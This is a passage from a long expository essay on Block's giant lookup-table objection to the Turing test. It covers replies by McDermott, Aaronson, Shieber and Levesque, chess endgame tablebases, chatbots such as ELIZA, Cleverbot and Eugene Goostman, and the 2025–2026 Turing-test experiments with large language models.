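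On this reading, Ben-Yami and Block disagree less than they appear to. Both think Block's definition leaves something out, because it counts only the replies a system gives and those it would have given to other remarks. Ben-Yami can add facts about where the words came from, while Block adds facts about processing. Their views differ on a case in one of Block's footnotes, in which a cosmic accident produces the same machine. Nobody supplied its words, but Block says it would be just as unintelligent, because all it does is search.

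### McDermott's ground rules and the troupe of actors

McDermott disputes the verdict itself. He calls the machine the Humongous-Table Program and thinks philosophers have dismissed it without asking how anyone could build it. He starts with three ground rules.

The table must be exhaustive. Block had suggested that a smaller set of trees, with some programming tricks, might do as well as an ordinary person. In McDermott's example of such a trick, a judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. The program stores the name in a slot and copies it into later replies, so the programmers don't have to write a separate tree for every possible name. But such a program is composing its replies, if only in a very simple way. A program with enough tricks to hold a conversation would no longer be obviously trivial, and Block would need a new argument to show that it was unintelligent.

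McDermott also rules out any table that thinking beings made by acting out all the conversations, as Block's programmers did. He begins with one actor at the other end of the line who pretends to be Aunt Bertha and improvises her replies. Nobody would accept this as a machine passing the test. Next he hires an actor for every remark the judge might make, and each records a reply before the judge types anything. When the judge types a remark, the matching recording plays and the actors start on replies to the next remark. A larger troupe can stay two turns ahead by recording a reply for every possible pair of remarks, and a still larger one can stay three ahead. Eventually the troupe has recorded every turn before the judge arrives, which produces Block's tree. McDermott argues that if the smaller troupes' recordings only relayed the actors' performance to the judge, the complete recording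 does too, because no particular length of delay could make the difference.

The series shows that the actors do the improvising at every stage, but it is less convincing as an argument that nothing changes. While the actors are only two turns ahead, they still use the judge's earlier remarks to choose which conversations to continue. Once they have recorded everything, they can no longer respond to anything the judge types, which is how Block distinguished his machine from a radio.

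The rule against actors also adds a condition to the definition that Block attacked, which mentions only a capacity to reply. Anyone who disqualifies a machine because of who wrote its replies no longer claims that this capacity alone is sufficient. McDermott says he isn't trying to rescue the Turing test, though he finds it hard to doubt that passing it would be enough to verify intelligence.

His remaining rule is to allow that a computer program might be able to model a human mind in every respect except, perhaps, what experiences feel like. He thinks that if no program could do this, there would be little point in discussing how programs might pass the test.

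### Turning a model of a mind into a table

With the actors excluded, McDermott gets the table from a program that models Aunt Bertha. A computer that runs for an hour passes through a finite number of states, and a program this complicated would almost certainly never repeat one, so a diagram of everything it could do in the hour is also a tree. The diagram leaves out how the program gets from one point to the next, which might involve stored facts about Bertha's marriage or a neural network. The argument is correct, but it proves only that a thinking program and a table can have the same diagram. Block specified a machine that only searches, and McDermott gives a separate argument for that case.

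Suppose the program has a store of facts, including the name of Bertha's cat. It reads a remark, works out a reply from the remark and the facts, updates the facts, and waits for the next remark. McDermott converts it into a table roughly as follows:

1. Add a clock, so that the program can go through this cycle only a limited number of times.
2. Just after the program reads a remark, add a separate branch for every remark that the judge could have typed.
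3. Each branch now has a known remark and a known set of facts, so work out the reply in advance and store it there. Keep the updated facts for the next turn. If the program would have used a random number, choose the number now.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 inside every branch until no time is left.
5. Rearrange the branches into a single list, in which each line gives the judge's remarks so far and the reply to print. Discard the facts, because the program no longer consults them.

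The conversion leaves every reply unchanged. Programmers already use software that makes similar changes to speed up ordinary programs. McDermott can find no plausible point in the conversion at which the intelligent program stops being intelligent.

Step 3 is the one that matters for improvisation. Before it, the program composes its reply after the judge has typed, whereas afterward it only looks up a reply that is already stored. A judge couldn't detect the change, but on Block's view he wouldn't need to, because psychologism is a claim about differences that judges can't detect.

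Beliefs are a harder case. In the original program, one stored fact about the cat affects every reply that mentions him, so changing "Admiral" to "Captain" there would make Bertha call him Captain for the rest of the hour. In the small tree described earlier, the name appears in at least four replies, and changing only one would make Bertha contradict herself. If a belief is a single state that helps produce many different responses, converting the program into a tree has removed Bertha's belief about the cat's name. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson make a related criticism, that the machine's earlier states play the wrong kind of role in causing its later ones. McDermott replies that the role differs only in detail.

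McDermott also has a more general reply. By the end of the conversion, the list already contains every way in which a fact could affect Bertha's behaviour, so a statement about what she believes is equivalent to a very long but finite statement about what she would say. Philosophers used to object to behaviourism that nobody could ever complete such a statement, and McDermott is right that somebody could in principle complete one for an hour's conversation. But Block's machine is a separate objection to behaviourism, and McDermott can't answer it by assuming that beliefs are nothing more than dispositions to reply.

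McDermott is more persuasive when he objects to treating part of the machine as a person. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare the machine to someone who can find square roots only by looking them up, and who therefore doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott replies that this treats one part of the computer as a person and then asks what that person understands. Ordinary computers also look up their instructions in tables, and that doesn't prove that no program could think. Block has a strong case that the capacity to reply isn't sufficient by itself for a mind, but he would need to explain which kinds of processing a mind requires. He says only that they must have a certain "richness", and wishes he could say more. McDermott, for his part, has shown that a table could be derived from a thinking program, but not that the table thinks.

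### Where the table came from

In the blog post *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, also asks how such a table could come to exist, though his concern is consciousness rather than intelligence. He argues that a table that talks like a person is extremely improbable, and that anyone who uses one in a thought experiment should explain where it came from.

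The obvious explanation for the table is that somebody used a complete description of a human brain to calculate its response to every possible input. In that case, Yudkowsky compares the table to a mobile phone, which produces talk about consciousness because a conscious person is speaking at the other end. He adds that the calculation would create an enormous number of people, some of them in extreme pain.

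This remark is a problem for McDermott, who describes his conversion as perfectly mindless. Step 3 works out how Bertha's program would reply to every remark the judge could make. If the program thinks when it runs, working out its replies in advance would seem to involve the same thinking. The table would then be a recording of a thinking being in every possible conversation, which the rule against actors was meant to exclude. McDermott could avoid this problem if the conversion found each reply by a shortcut that skipped the program's reasoning, but he gives no reason to expect one.

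Yudkowsky next considers a table that somebody picks out of a huge collection of random ones because it sounds human. He traces its consciousness to whatever did the picking. He thinks a table chosen purely by chance would not be conscious, since there has "got to be more to it than inputs and outputs". He offers this as an opinion, without an argument, and it agrees with what Block's footnote says about intelligence. McDermott could object that the accidental table might match, entry for entry, one that he had converted from a model of a mind. Anyone who thinks that only a thing's present structure matters has to judge the two tables alike.

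Luck of this kind is almost impossible even on a tiny scale. Suppose, generously, that one random string of characters in a million makes a fitting reply at a given point in a conversation. The chance of filling all 14 places in Bertha's small tree with fitting replies is then one in 10⁸⁴. A judge who receives fitting replies can therefore ignore accident as an explanation. Either something is composing the replies now, or some earlier process produced or selected them because they fitted. That process need not have been a mind, because natural selection also gives animals responses that suit their surroundings. However, there is no known case of natural selection producing one side of a conversation.

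## How large the table would have to be

The small tree for Aunt Bertha needed 14 stored replies, because the judge had two possible remarks at each of three turns. If the judge can make b different remarks at each turn and the conversation lasts n turns, the tree needs b + b² + … + bⁿ replies. When b is large, nearly all the replies belong to the last turn, so bⁿ is a good estimate of the total. Each extra turn multiplies the number of replies by about b, and this growth is called the *combinatorial explosion*.

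### Counting the judge's remarks

McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters per turn. A standard keyboard has 94 visible characters and a space, so there are 95⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible strings of 500 characters. Almost all of them are gibberish, but an exhaustive table needs entries for those too, because a judge might type one and a person would make some comment in reply.

McDermott therefore limits what the judge may type, so that the table can be smaller. The judge must build each remark from at most 85 words, chosen from the 10,000 most common in English. He may add up to 40 characters of made-up words, such as names, and up to 10 punctuation marks. These limits also make it harder for him to draw a large 4 out of slashes and x's and ask what number it is. McDermott's "extremely crude" estimate is that 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ remarks remain possible. Most of the exponent comes from the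 common words, because 85 places with 10,000 choices each give 10³⁴⁰ strings.

He puts the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths. A Planck length is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, far smaller than any measured particle. Even if each cube could hold a complete reply, the replies to the judge's first remark would fill about 1.7 × 10¹⁸² universes.

For a conversation of fifty turns the calculation is

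(10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰ = 10^(367 × 50) = 10^18,350.

McDermott's 2013 draft gives 10^17,500. That exponent is 350 × 50, but it should be 367 × 50, or 18,350. He squares and cubes 10³⁶⁷ correctly a few pages later, and the slip doesn't affect his argument. A more serious problem is that nobody could type this much in an hour. Fifty remarks of 500 characters come to 25,000 characters, or about seven a second with no pause to read the replies. But even if the judge typed only a tenth as much, the exponent would still be about 1,840.

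McDermott also leaves out the timing of the judge's typing, which would make the table bigger. A judge could type "Mary had a little lamb" twice, once slowly and once quickly, and ask which was faster. A person who watched the letters appear could answer, but a table would need a separate entry for every possible timing of every remark. McDermott avoids this by delivering each remark to the machine all at once.

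### Finite, and therefore computable

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses the same imaginary table to defend computers. His target is the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematicians can do something no computer could ever do. Aaronson's argument runs as follows:

1. People decide that someone else is conscious after a short exchange, sometimes of a few seconds. So there is an upper limit on how many bits two people would exchange before deciding, and he sets it very generously at 10²⁰.
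2. The number of possible histories of up to 10²⁰ bits is finite.
3. A table could pair each history with what a particular person would do next.
4. A program can contain any finite table, so this function is computable.

The table would have about 2^(10²⁰) entries, a number with some 3 × 10¹⁹ digits. McDermott's number has only 18,351 digits. But Aaronson only needs the table to be finite. He concludes that nobody can use computability theory to show that computers must fail the Turing test.

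Penrose replied that a computer might contain the right answers by chance and still understand nothing. Aaronson objects that this abandons Penrose's original claim, which was that there is a task at which people succeed and computers fail. According to Aaronson, Penrose is now asking what goes on inside a computer that succeeds.

Anyone who still thinks computers cannot pass the Turing test has to argue that passing it would take too many resources. The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers takes roughly n² steps, while a table of all the products has 10²ⁿ entries. For ten-digit numbers, that is about 100 steps against 10²⁰ entries. Computer scientists call growth like n² polynomial and usually consider it manageable, whereas exponential growth, like the table's, soon exceeds any machine's capacity. A sceptic could conjecture that every program able to pass the test needs exponential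 resources, so that the giant table is essentially the best anyone can do. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this and little hope of proving it, since mathematicians cannot yet prove much better-defined conjectures about the resources computation requires. Anyone who thinks the brain is itself an efficient computer already believes the conjecture is false.

### The longest test a table could pass

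In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) uses the computer science concept of an *interactive proof* to work out how long a conversation would have to be before no table in this universe could sustain it. In an interactive proof, a verifier asks a prover randomly chosen questions until the chance of being fooled is as small as she likes.

Suppose the prover claims that two large networks of points and lines are different, not one network drawn in two ways. The verifier secretly picks one, redraws it with the points scrambled, and asks the prover which it was. If the networks differ, a prover who can compare them always answers correctly. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of answering correctly in all of k rounds is 1 in 2ᵏ. For twenty rounds, that is about one in a million.

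Shieber treats the Turing test as a similar procedure, though he offers this as an analogy, not a mathematical result. If a machine would reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible tests, its chance of doing so in more than three quarters of k random tests is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Good performance on a random sample is therefore strong evidence that the machine could handle a large share of the tests it never took, and a table would need entries for those tests too.

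Shieber then estimates how many entries the universe could hold. He assumes one bit per cubic Planck length and a universe at most 15 billion light years wide, which gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, and rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. To count the possible tests, he uses Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2ᴸ likely remarks of L characters. This number reaches 10²⁰⁰ when L is about 664. Shieber rounds this to 670 characters, or around 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say.

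Beyond this length, each extra character halves the share of tests the table can cover. At 680 characters, a table with 10²⁰⁰ entries covers about one test in 50,000. If a person would pass nine such tests in ten, one success multiplies the odds against a table by 0.9 × 50,000 = 45,000. Errors in the physics would change the estimate little. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise only to about 4,000 characters.

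Shieber's assumption of one bit per character is generous because it keeps the table small. McDermott's 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ remarks of 500 characters correspond to about 2.4 bits per character. At one bit, there would be only 2⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁵⁰ remarks, and the universe would have room for replies to all of them. Shieber's figure is lower because he counts remarks that are typical of English, but a judge trying to catch a machine has no reason to stick to those.

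Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, no longer relies on the size of the universe. A machine has to fetch its replies, and no signal travels faster than light, so distant storage is useless in a short test. If a spherical machine has radius r, the longest test it can pass is

t = log₂(αr³) ÷ β,

where α is the number of bits it can store per cubic light-second (a light-second is the distance light travels in a second), including the constant for the volume of a sphere, and β is the rate at which the judge supplies information. At 200 words a minute and five bits a word, β is about 16.7 bits per second. With r set by the age of the universe, t comes to 36.6 seconds, and a universe ten times older would add only 0.6 of a second.

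Next he requires that a signal can reach the edge of the machine and return before the test ends, so t is at least 2r. The largest such machine has a radius of 13.5 light-seconds, about ten times the distance to the Moon, and can pass a test of about 27 seconds. A tighter limit from quantum gravity, based on a region's surface area instead of its volume, cuts the length of the test to 18 seconds. A machine one mile in radius that stores a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre could pass a test of 5.6 seconds, which is closer to the "few seconds" that Shieber mentions in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*.

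These speeds are for talking, but Turing's judges type. At 40 words a minute, the same calculation gives a little over two minutes, which is close to the five-minute conversations in Turing's forecast. Suppose the judge types for half of the five minutes, producing 500 characters. The largest possible machine can cover about 456. Because of the 44 missing characters, the table has an answer to only about one test in 20 trillion. For the hour-long conversation that Block imagined, the shortfall is far greater.

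### Adding twenty numbers

Nobody has a full theory of conversation, so it is hard to say what a program that converses must be doing. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) chose addition as a simpler case. He was answering John Searle, who had imagined a man with no knowledge of Chinese answering messages in Chinese by following the instructions in a book. Searle held that the man would not understand Chinese even if he memorized the book, but Levesque replied that this depends on what the book contains.

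Levesque imagines someone who can't add and who is given lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to sum. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The reader uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and eventually reaches an entry that gives the total. Someone who memorised Book A would produce correct sums without knowing how to add, as Searle would expect. But the book has (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque assumes the universe has only about 10¹⁰⁰ atoms. A partial copy with 10²⁰ of the answers would be useless, because the chance that it contains the total for a random list is one in 10¹⁸⁰.

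Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It has a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque argues that anyone who learns Book B has learned to add, since this is how schools teach addition.

Levesque's Book C is harder to classify. It comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, 10²⁰ entries, which he puts at the limit of what engineers could build when he wrote. The reader uses the device to add each number on the list to a running total, and handles the carrying separately. Levesque counts this as real addition because it works like the school method, with ten-digit blocks in place of single digits. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, someone using the device would just be looking up the answer.

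So the same store can belong to a lookup table in one task and to a process of composition in another, depending on whether the complete answer existed before the question was asked. Levesque uses a slightly different criterion. He thinks people credit the user of Book B with knowing how to add because they can see how easily the method extends to longer lists, while no version of Book A extends at all.

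Levesque's step from addition back to Chinese is less secure. He is right that if even a 200-digit message is too much for a table, an unrestricted conversation must be too. But he also wants to conclude that the man with the book would understand Chinese. Any compact procedure that gets every sum right plausibly counts as adding. Levesque admits, though, that the user of Book B may never have heard of addition and may not realise that the symbols stand for numbers. Someone who conversed in Chinese without realising that the symbols were about anything would not understand Chinese.

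### What a small program must be doing

The inference from compactness combines these results. If a program replies sensibly in a random sample of long conversations, it could very probably do so in a large share of all conversations of that length. That share contains far more conversations than the program has room to store, so it must be working out its replies after the judge has typed.

If the program is small, even a short conversation can rule out a table. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. At one bit per entry and one bit of information per character, a table of that size can cover only about 43 characters of conversation, roughly the length of "What did your grandmother do on Sundays?" Aaronson gives the human brain about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Even if each stored a thousand bits, a table in the brain could cover only about 56 characters. People therefore cannot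 be tables of this kind. This is a better reason than the one Block gave when critics asked what he would say if people were such tables, which was that the idea is absurd.

Compactness shows that the program does substantial work when the input arrives, which is slightly different from showing that it composes its output, because many inputs can share one output. The total of twenty ten-digit numbers is always less than 200 billion, so a list of every possible total would fit on a large hard disk. A machine could store all the answers and still have to add up the numbers to find the right one. Likewise, a program with a modest stock of finished sentences might choose among them by a complicated analysis of the conversation. It would compose nothing, but it would not be a lookup table either, since it would do much more than find a matching pair.

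A judge can close this gap by asking for outputs that vary as much as the inputs do. For example, he can type new sentences of 500 characters and ask for the words of each in reverse order, so that every sentence requires a different answer. No machine could hold all the answers in advance, so one that reliably gets them right has to compose them. Reversing words is a trivial kind of composition, and so is a pocket calculator's arithmetic. Compactness is more interesting when the replies must also suit the whole range of things people talk about.

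### Physical limits and Block's argument

Block needed only a conceivable machine, but he also suggested that his might be physically possible. If matter is infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, the tapes could fit in a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that the limit based on surface area holds however finely matter divides. That is a good answer to Block's suggestion about physical possibility, but Block can still imagine a world with different laws.

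In his 2007 paper, Shieber agrees that the machine is conceivable and that passing a Turing test therefore doesn't logically entail intelligence. He proposes accepting a slightly weaker standard of proof, with a tiny chance of error and a very modest assumption about physics. Descartes had claimed much the same degree of certainty when he called his talking machine "morally impossible". Shieber goes further in the abstract of his 2014 paper, where he calls the objection from memorising machines invalid. He is right if the test is meant as evidence in the actual universe, but the definition that Block attacked remains refuted.

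Block would also object that a rule against exponential storage is a condition on how the machine works inside. Shieber's best point is that a judge can check this particular condition from outside. Because physics limits how much the machine can store, a long enough conversation shows that it isn't relying on stored responses.

Aaronson describes a view on which the giant table isn't conscious but a program with exactly the same responses is, because it is compact. He says the idea flatters his pride as a complexity theorist, but he is reluctant to endorse it. The view is implausible if it means that being small is itself part of having a mind, because a woman with an enormous, unused table attached to her brain would go on thinking as before. Size matters as evidence of how something produces its replies. Some critics of Searle concluded that a compact program that converses well must contain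 representations of concepts and abilities to learn and reason. This plausibly explains how such a program could work, but no one has derived it from the program's size alone.

Appealing to compactness also does not answer Block's example of a computer that calculates the paths of the particles in your body, because that computer stores no replies. Shieber acknowledges that he has answered only the argument from memorising machines and that another argument against the Turing test might succeed.

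Shieber's comparison with interactive proofs has two practical consequences. First, the judge has to know that the machine has no outside help, because a small device can pass by relaying her questions to a person, as Jones relayed the grandmasters' moves. Second, the transcript is good evidence only for the person who chose the questions. If a judge sticks to a topic that she knows the programmers have prepared, the transcript may look just as impressive as one from a genuine test. He calls this a "cooked demo", and says that the only way to be sure of avoiding one is to ask the questions yourself.

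## Machines that run on stored answers

A table for an hour's conversation would not fit in the universe, but chess players have used exhaustive tables for smaller problems since the 1970s. An *endgame tablebase* has an entry for every legal position with a given set of pieces, such as a king and rook against a king. The entry gives the result if both sides play perfectly and, usually, how many moves it takes. A program can choose a move without looking further ahead by looking up the position that each legal move leads to and picking the move with the best entry.

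Programs that converse from a stock of lines are nowhere near exhaustive, yet several of them have fooled human judges.

### Working backwards from checkmate

Programmers build an endgame table by starting from finished games:

1. The program lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black.
2. It marks every checkmate as a loss for the player whose turn it is.
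3. It marks a position as a win if at least one legal move leads to a loss for the opponent.
4. It marks a position as a loss if every legal move leads to a win for the opponent.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds nothing new to mark. The remaining positions are draws.

A capture leaves fewer pieces on the board, so programmers have to finish the smaller tables first.

Suppose Black has only a king, on a8, and White has a king on b6 and a rook on c8. (The letter gives the column and the number gives the row.) The rook attacks Black's king, which has no safe square, so this is checkmate. If the rook is on c1 instead and it is White's turn, White can give checkmate by moving it to c8, so step 3 marks a win. If Black's king is on b8, with the rook still on c1, and it is Black's turn, the only legal move is to a8, which allows the checkmate, so step 4 marks a loss.

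If it is White's turn in that last position, he cannot checkmate immediately. But he can move the rook from c1 to c2, and Black still has to step into the corner. A chess teacher would call this a waiting move, meant to pass the turn to Black. The program that builds the table has no concept of waiting and finds only that one of White's moves leads to a position on its list of losses.

Counting mirror images once, there are about 424 trillion legal chess positions with seven pieces. In 2012 a team at Moscow State University finished tables for nearly all of them, which took up 140 terabytes. By 2018 a more compact format called Syzygy needed only about 18 terabytes, or roughly a third of a bit per position. It takes less space partly because it records less about each position, and it can be compressed this far because similar positions usually have the same result. Nobody expects a table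 for the whole of chess, because a game starts with 32 pieces and going from six pieces to seven multiplied the number of positions by more than a hundred.

### Wins that nobody had thought of

From the middle of the nineteenth century, chess books taught that a knight could draw against two bishops if the defender reached a certain position near a corner. In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built a table for this ending and found that the bishops nearly always win, though they may need 66 moves. In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a win in the ending of queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight that takes 517 moves just to force the decisive capture. In tournaments a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so this win has no practical use. Even strong players cannot explain what most of its moves are for.

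A table can also surprise an opponent. In the late 1970s Thompson's program defended with a rook against the queen of Walter Browne, an American grandmaster. Players considered this an easy win for the queen, but Browne failed to win within fifty moves. After studying the ending he tried again and won on the fiftieth move. Someone watching only the moves might have credited the program with an inventive defence.

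The argument from improvisation assumes that a store can return only what somebody put into it. These tables show that somebody can put a move into a store without having thought of it. Thompson wrote a procedure that produced moves neither he nor anybody else had considered. Block could credit one of his programmers with any pun his machine made, but nobody can take that kind of credit for the 300th move of the long win. The program that built the table found that move by comparing vast numbers of positions, and a program that plays from the table years later only retrieves it.

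A chess lookup table returns stored responses, however original they look. If two players agree to remove one square from the board, the table's entries are no longer reliable, but a person who knows chess can start thinking about the new game at once. A programmer could build a table for the new game, but would have to repeat the whole calculation.

Nobody could fill Block's table for conversation by the same method. The chess procedure starts from checkmate, which the rules define exactly. Conversation has no final positions that a rule marks as sensible, and a program that filled in the replies would already need to be able to tell fitting replies from silly ones.

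### ELIZA and Cleverbot

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script, which imitates a psychotherapist, contains keywords, patterns to look for around them, and templates for replies. If a user types "I am worried about my exam", ELIZA changes "I am" to "you are" and "my" to "your". The result fits the pattern "you are" followed by any words. One template for this pattern is "How long have you been" followed by those words, so ELIZA asks, "How long have you been worried about your exam?"

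ELIZA composed that question only after the user typed, though in the weak sense that a calculator composes a total. When no keyword matches, ELIZA uses a stored response such as "Please go on." Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking.

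Cleverbot, which the British programmer Rollo Carpenter put online in 2008, comes closer to Block's machine. It searches its records of past conversations for a remark like the one the user has just typed, and returns what a person once said in reply. Each reply therefore existed before the conversation in which Cleverbot uses it. Cleverbot's users, rather than Carpenter, supplied these replies, as Block's programmers did for his machine, though much less thoroughly.

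Cleverbot has held more than 150 million conversations. If each supplied twenty remarks, it would have three billion stored remarks. By Shieber's estimate of one bit per character, that is enough to cover remarks of about 31 characters, shorter than most sentences. So Cleverbot has to rely on partial matches, and it often contradicts itself because its lines come from different people. It may say it has two cats, then say it has never owned a pet when the user asks their names.

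Cleverbot still did well at a festival in Guwahati, India, in 2011. It scored 59.3% human across 1,334 votes, and the real people in the same event scored only 63.3%. But most of the voters were watching conversations on a screen and could not ask their own questions, so they could not test Cleverbot on anything its stored responses didn't cover.

### Why short tests favour a small stock

The first contest for the Loebner Prize, at Boston's Computer Museum in 1991, shows how much the rules matter. Shieber, who was a referee, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The organisers advertised in a newspaper to recruit ten judges with no special knowledge of computing. Each conversation had to keep to one topic, and the judges had to avoid "trickery or guile". After equipment failures, each judge had about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people.

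Joseph Weintraub's program won, and five of the ten judges took it for a person. It used many of ELIZA's tricks, often badly. When a judge ended a remark with "aren't you?", the program sent the remark back ending in "aren't i?" But Weintraub had entered it under the topic "whimsical conversation", so nonsense suited the topic. Shieber calls this strategy "parry's finesse", after PARRY, a program of the early 1970s that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, who, like PARRY, change the subject and ignore questions. Weizenbaum mocked the result by proposing a model of a patient who never responds, which would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

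After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later, but the rules forbade typing gibberish. During the contest, three judges mistook a woman answering questions about Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them in the belief that no human would know so much.

Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that claimed to be a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, fooled 33% of the judges in a 2014 contest. Judges could attribute its ignorance and poor English to its supposed age and nationality. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, Aaronson reports asking it whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. It said it would have to think about that later, and asked where he was from. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it answered, "Something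 between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" Two questions later, it repeated that answer word for word about an ant. One of its creators, Vladimir Veselov, freely admitted that the conditions of the contest had made things easier.

Deflection gives a program something to say to any remark, and a persona makes the deflection believable. Changing the subject with a question also narrows the likely replies. A judge who is asked "What is your job?" will probably name a job, and a programmer can prepare for that. The huge number of possible conversations is then much less of a problem, if the judge cooperates.

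The longer a conversation lasts, the more likely a program that relies on stored answers is to be detected. As an invented example, suppose a program has a good stored answer to 70% of the things people usually say to strangers and deflects the rest, and that a judge forgives two deflections in three. It then gets through each exchange undetected with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × ⅔ = 0.9. Its chance of getting through four exchanges is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, but its chance of getting through twenty is only 12%. If the judge instead asks questions for which the program has a stored answer only 1% of the time, and forgives no deflections, its chance of getting through even two exchanges is one in 10,000.

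### Jones and Bergen's test

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the best-known modern experiment, first released in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each round, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the judge decided which was the person. The final analysis covered 1,023 rounds, with a median of eight messages per conversation.

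Jones and Bergen tested three language models and a version of ELIZA. They told the models to convince the judge that they were human, and also told some of them to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The *win rate* is the share of rounds in which the judge picked the machine as the human. A system passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, the rate expected if judges guessed.

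| System | Win rate, 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

The fifteen-minute results come from a replication with 205 new Prolific participants and 396 rounds. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The first column includes the students, who were better judges and lowered LLaMa's rate to about its fifteen-minute level. Among Prolific participants alone, the rate fell with the extra time from 65% to 56% for LLaMa and from 27% to 17% for ELIZA. Both falls are small enough to be chance, so the replication shows that the models still pass at fifteen minutes but doesn't settle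 whether the extra time helps judges.

This design answers some complaints about earlier contests, because each judge compared the machine directly with a person and could ask anything. But *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing wanted to know whether judges would be wrong as often about a machine as about a man pretending to be a woman, and that Jones and Bergen didn't run that comparison.

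Later studies tried different conditions. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish to be harder for a model because less Finnish text is available for training. They ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2 and no time limit, and each game lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage over chance. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models judged one another in group discussions, and the people sometimes mistook models for humans.

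The Finnish test is also relevant to the persona. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, quotes Bergen as saying that models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so. Segersven and Henttonen let the model work this out by giving it the description of the experiment that the human players received and having it write its own instructions. The judges still did no better than chance.

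### What the judges were judging

Judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute studies made small talk in 61% of rounds and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often cited style, such as a typing error or a casual phrase. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they thought it too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain the models' success, because a machine that passes must seem more human than half of the people it competes with. This argument isn't convincing if judges go by style, since a machine can then beat a person on style alone. In Finland, judges who relied on language, especially colloquial words, were wrong more often than right.

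The transcripts also contained clues that the judges missed. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations to other programs and asked which of each pair had a human witness. People had chosen correctly in 55% of these pairs, while the language model Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78% and GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, in 89%. Opus was right every time when the machine was ELIZA, but only 59% of the time when it was a model with a persona. GPTZero did little better than chance on ELIZA, whose sentences are unlike a language model's. The newer language models may have had an advantage, since their training could have included text by the models they were judging. Even so, "indistinguishable" in these experiments means indistinguishable to a particular group of people who had a few minutes to decide.

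A win rate is a poor measure of the ability to compose new sentences. GPT-4.5 scored 36% without the persona and 73% with it, but only the instructions had changed, and the network's ability to compose can hardly have doubled. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either group of judges. A single verdict of "human" is therefore weak evidence. GPT-4.5 with the persona was only about three times as likely as ELIZA to receive one (73% against 23%).

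The judges' questions are more informative than their verdicts. Judges were right most often when they typed something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Jones and Bergen can't say whether the method worked or whether better judges happened to choose it. But it is Weintraub's method for exposing his own program, and a stock of ordinary small talk contains no reply suited to it. Few judges tried it. Most kept to subjects that people have already written a great deal about. A fitting reply on such a subject might be new or might closely follow something in the model's training text, and the judges couldn't check which.

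## Scientific theories that predict beyond their data

A theory that fits every known observation may be right about the world, or it may only summarise the observations. Scientists try to find out which by using the theory to predict something nobody has observed yet. The argument from improvisation is based on a similar check for minds. In this analogy, a mind is like a theory, its inputs are like the theory's data, and a fitting reply to a new remark is like a correct prediction.

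### An almanac and a law

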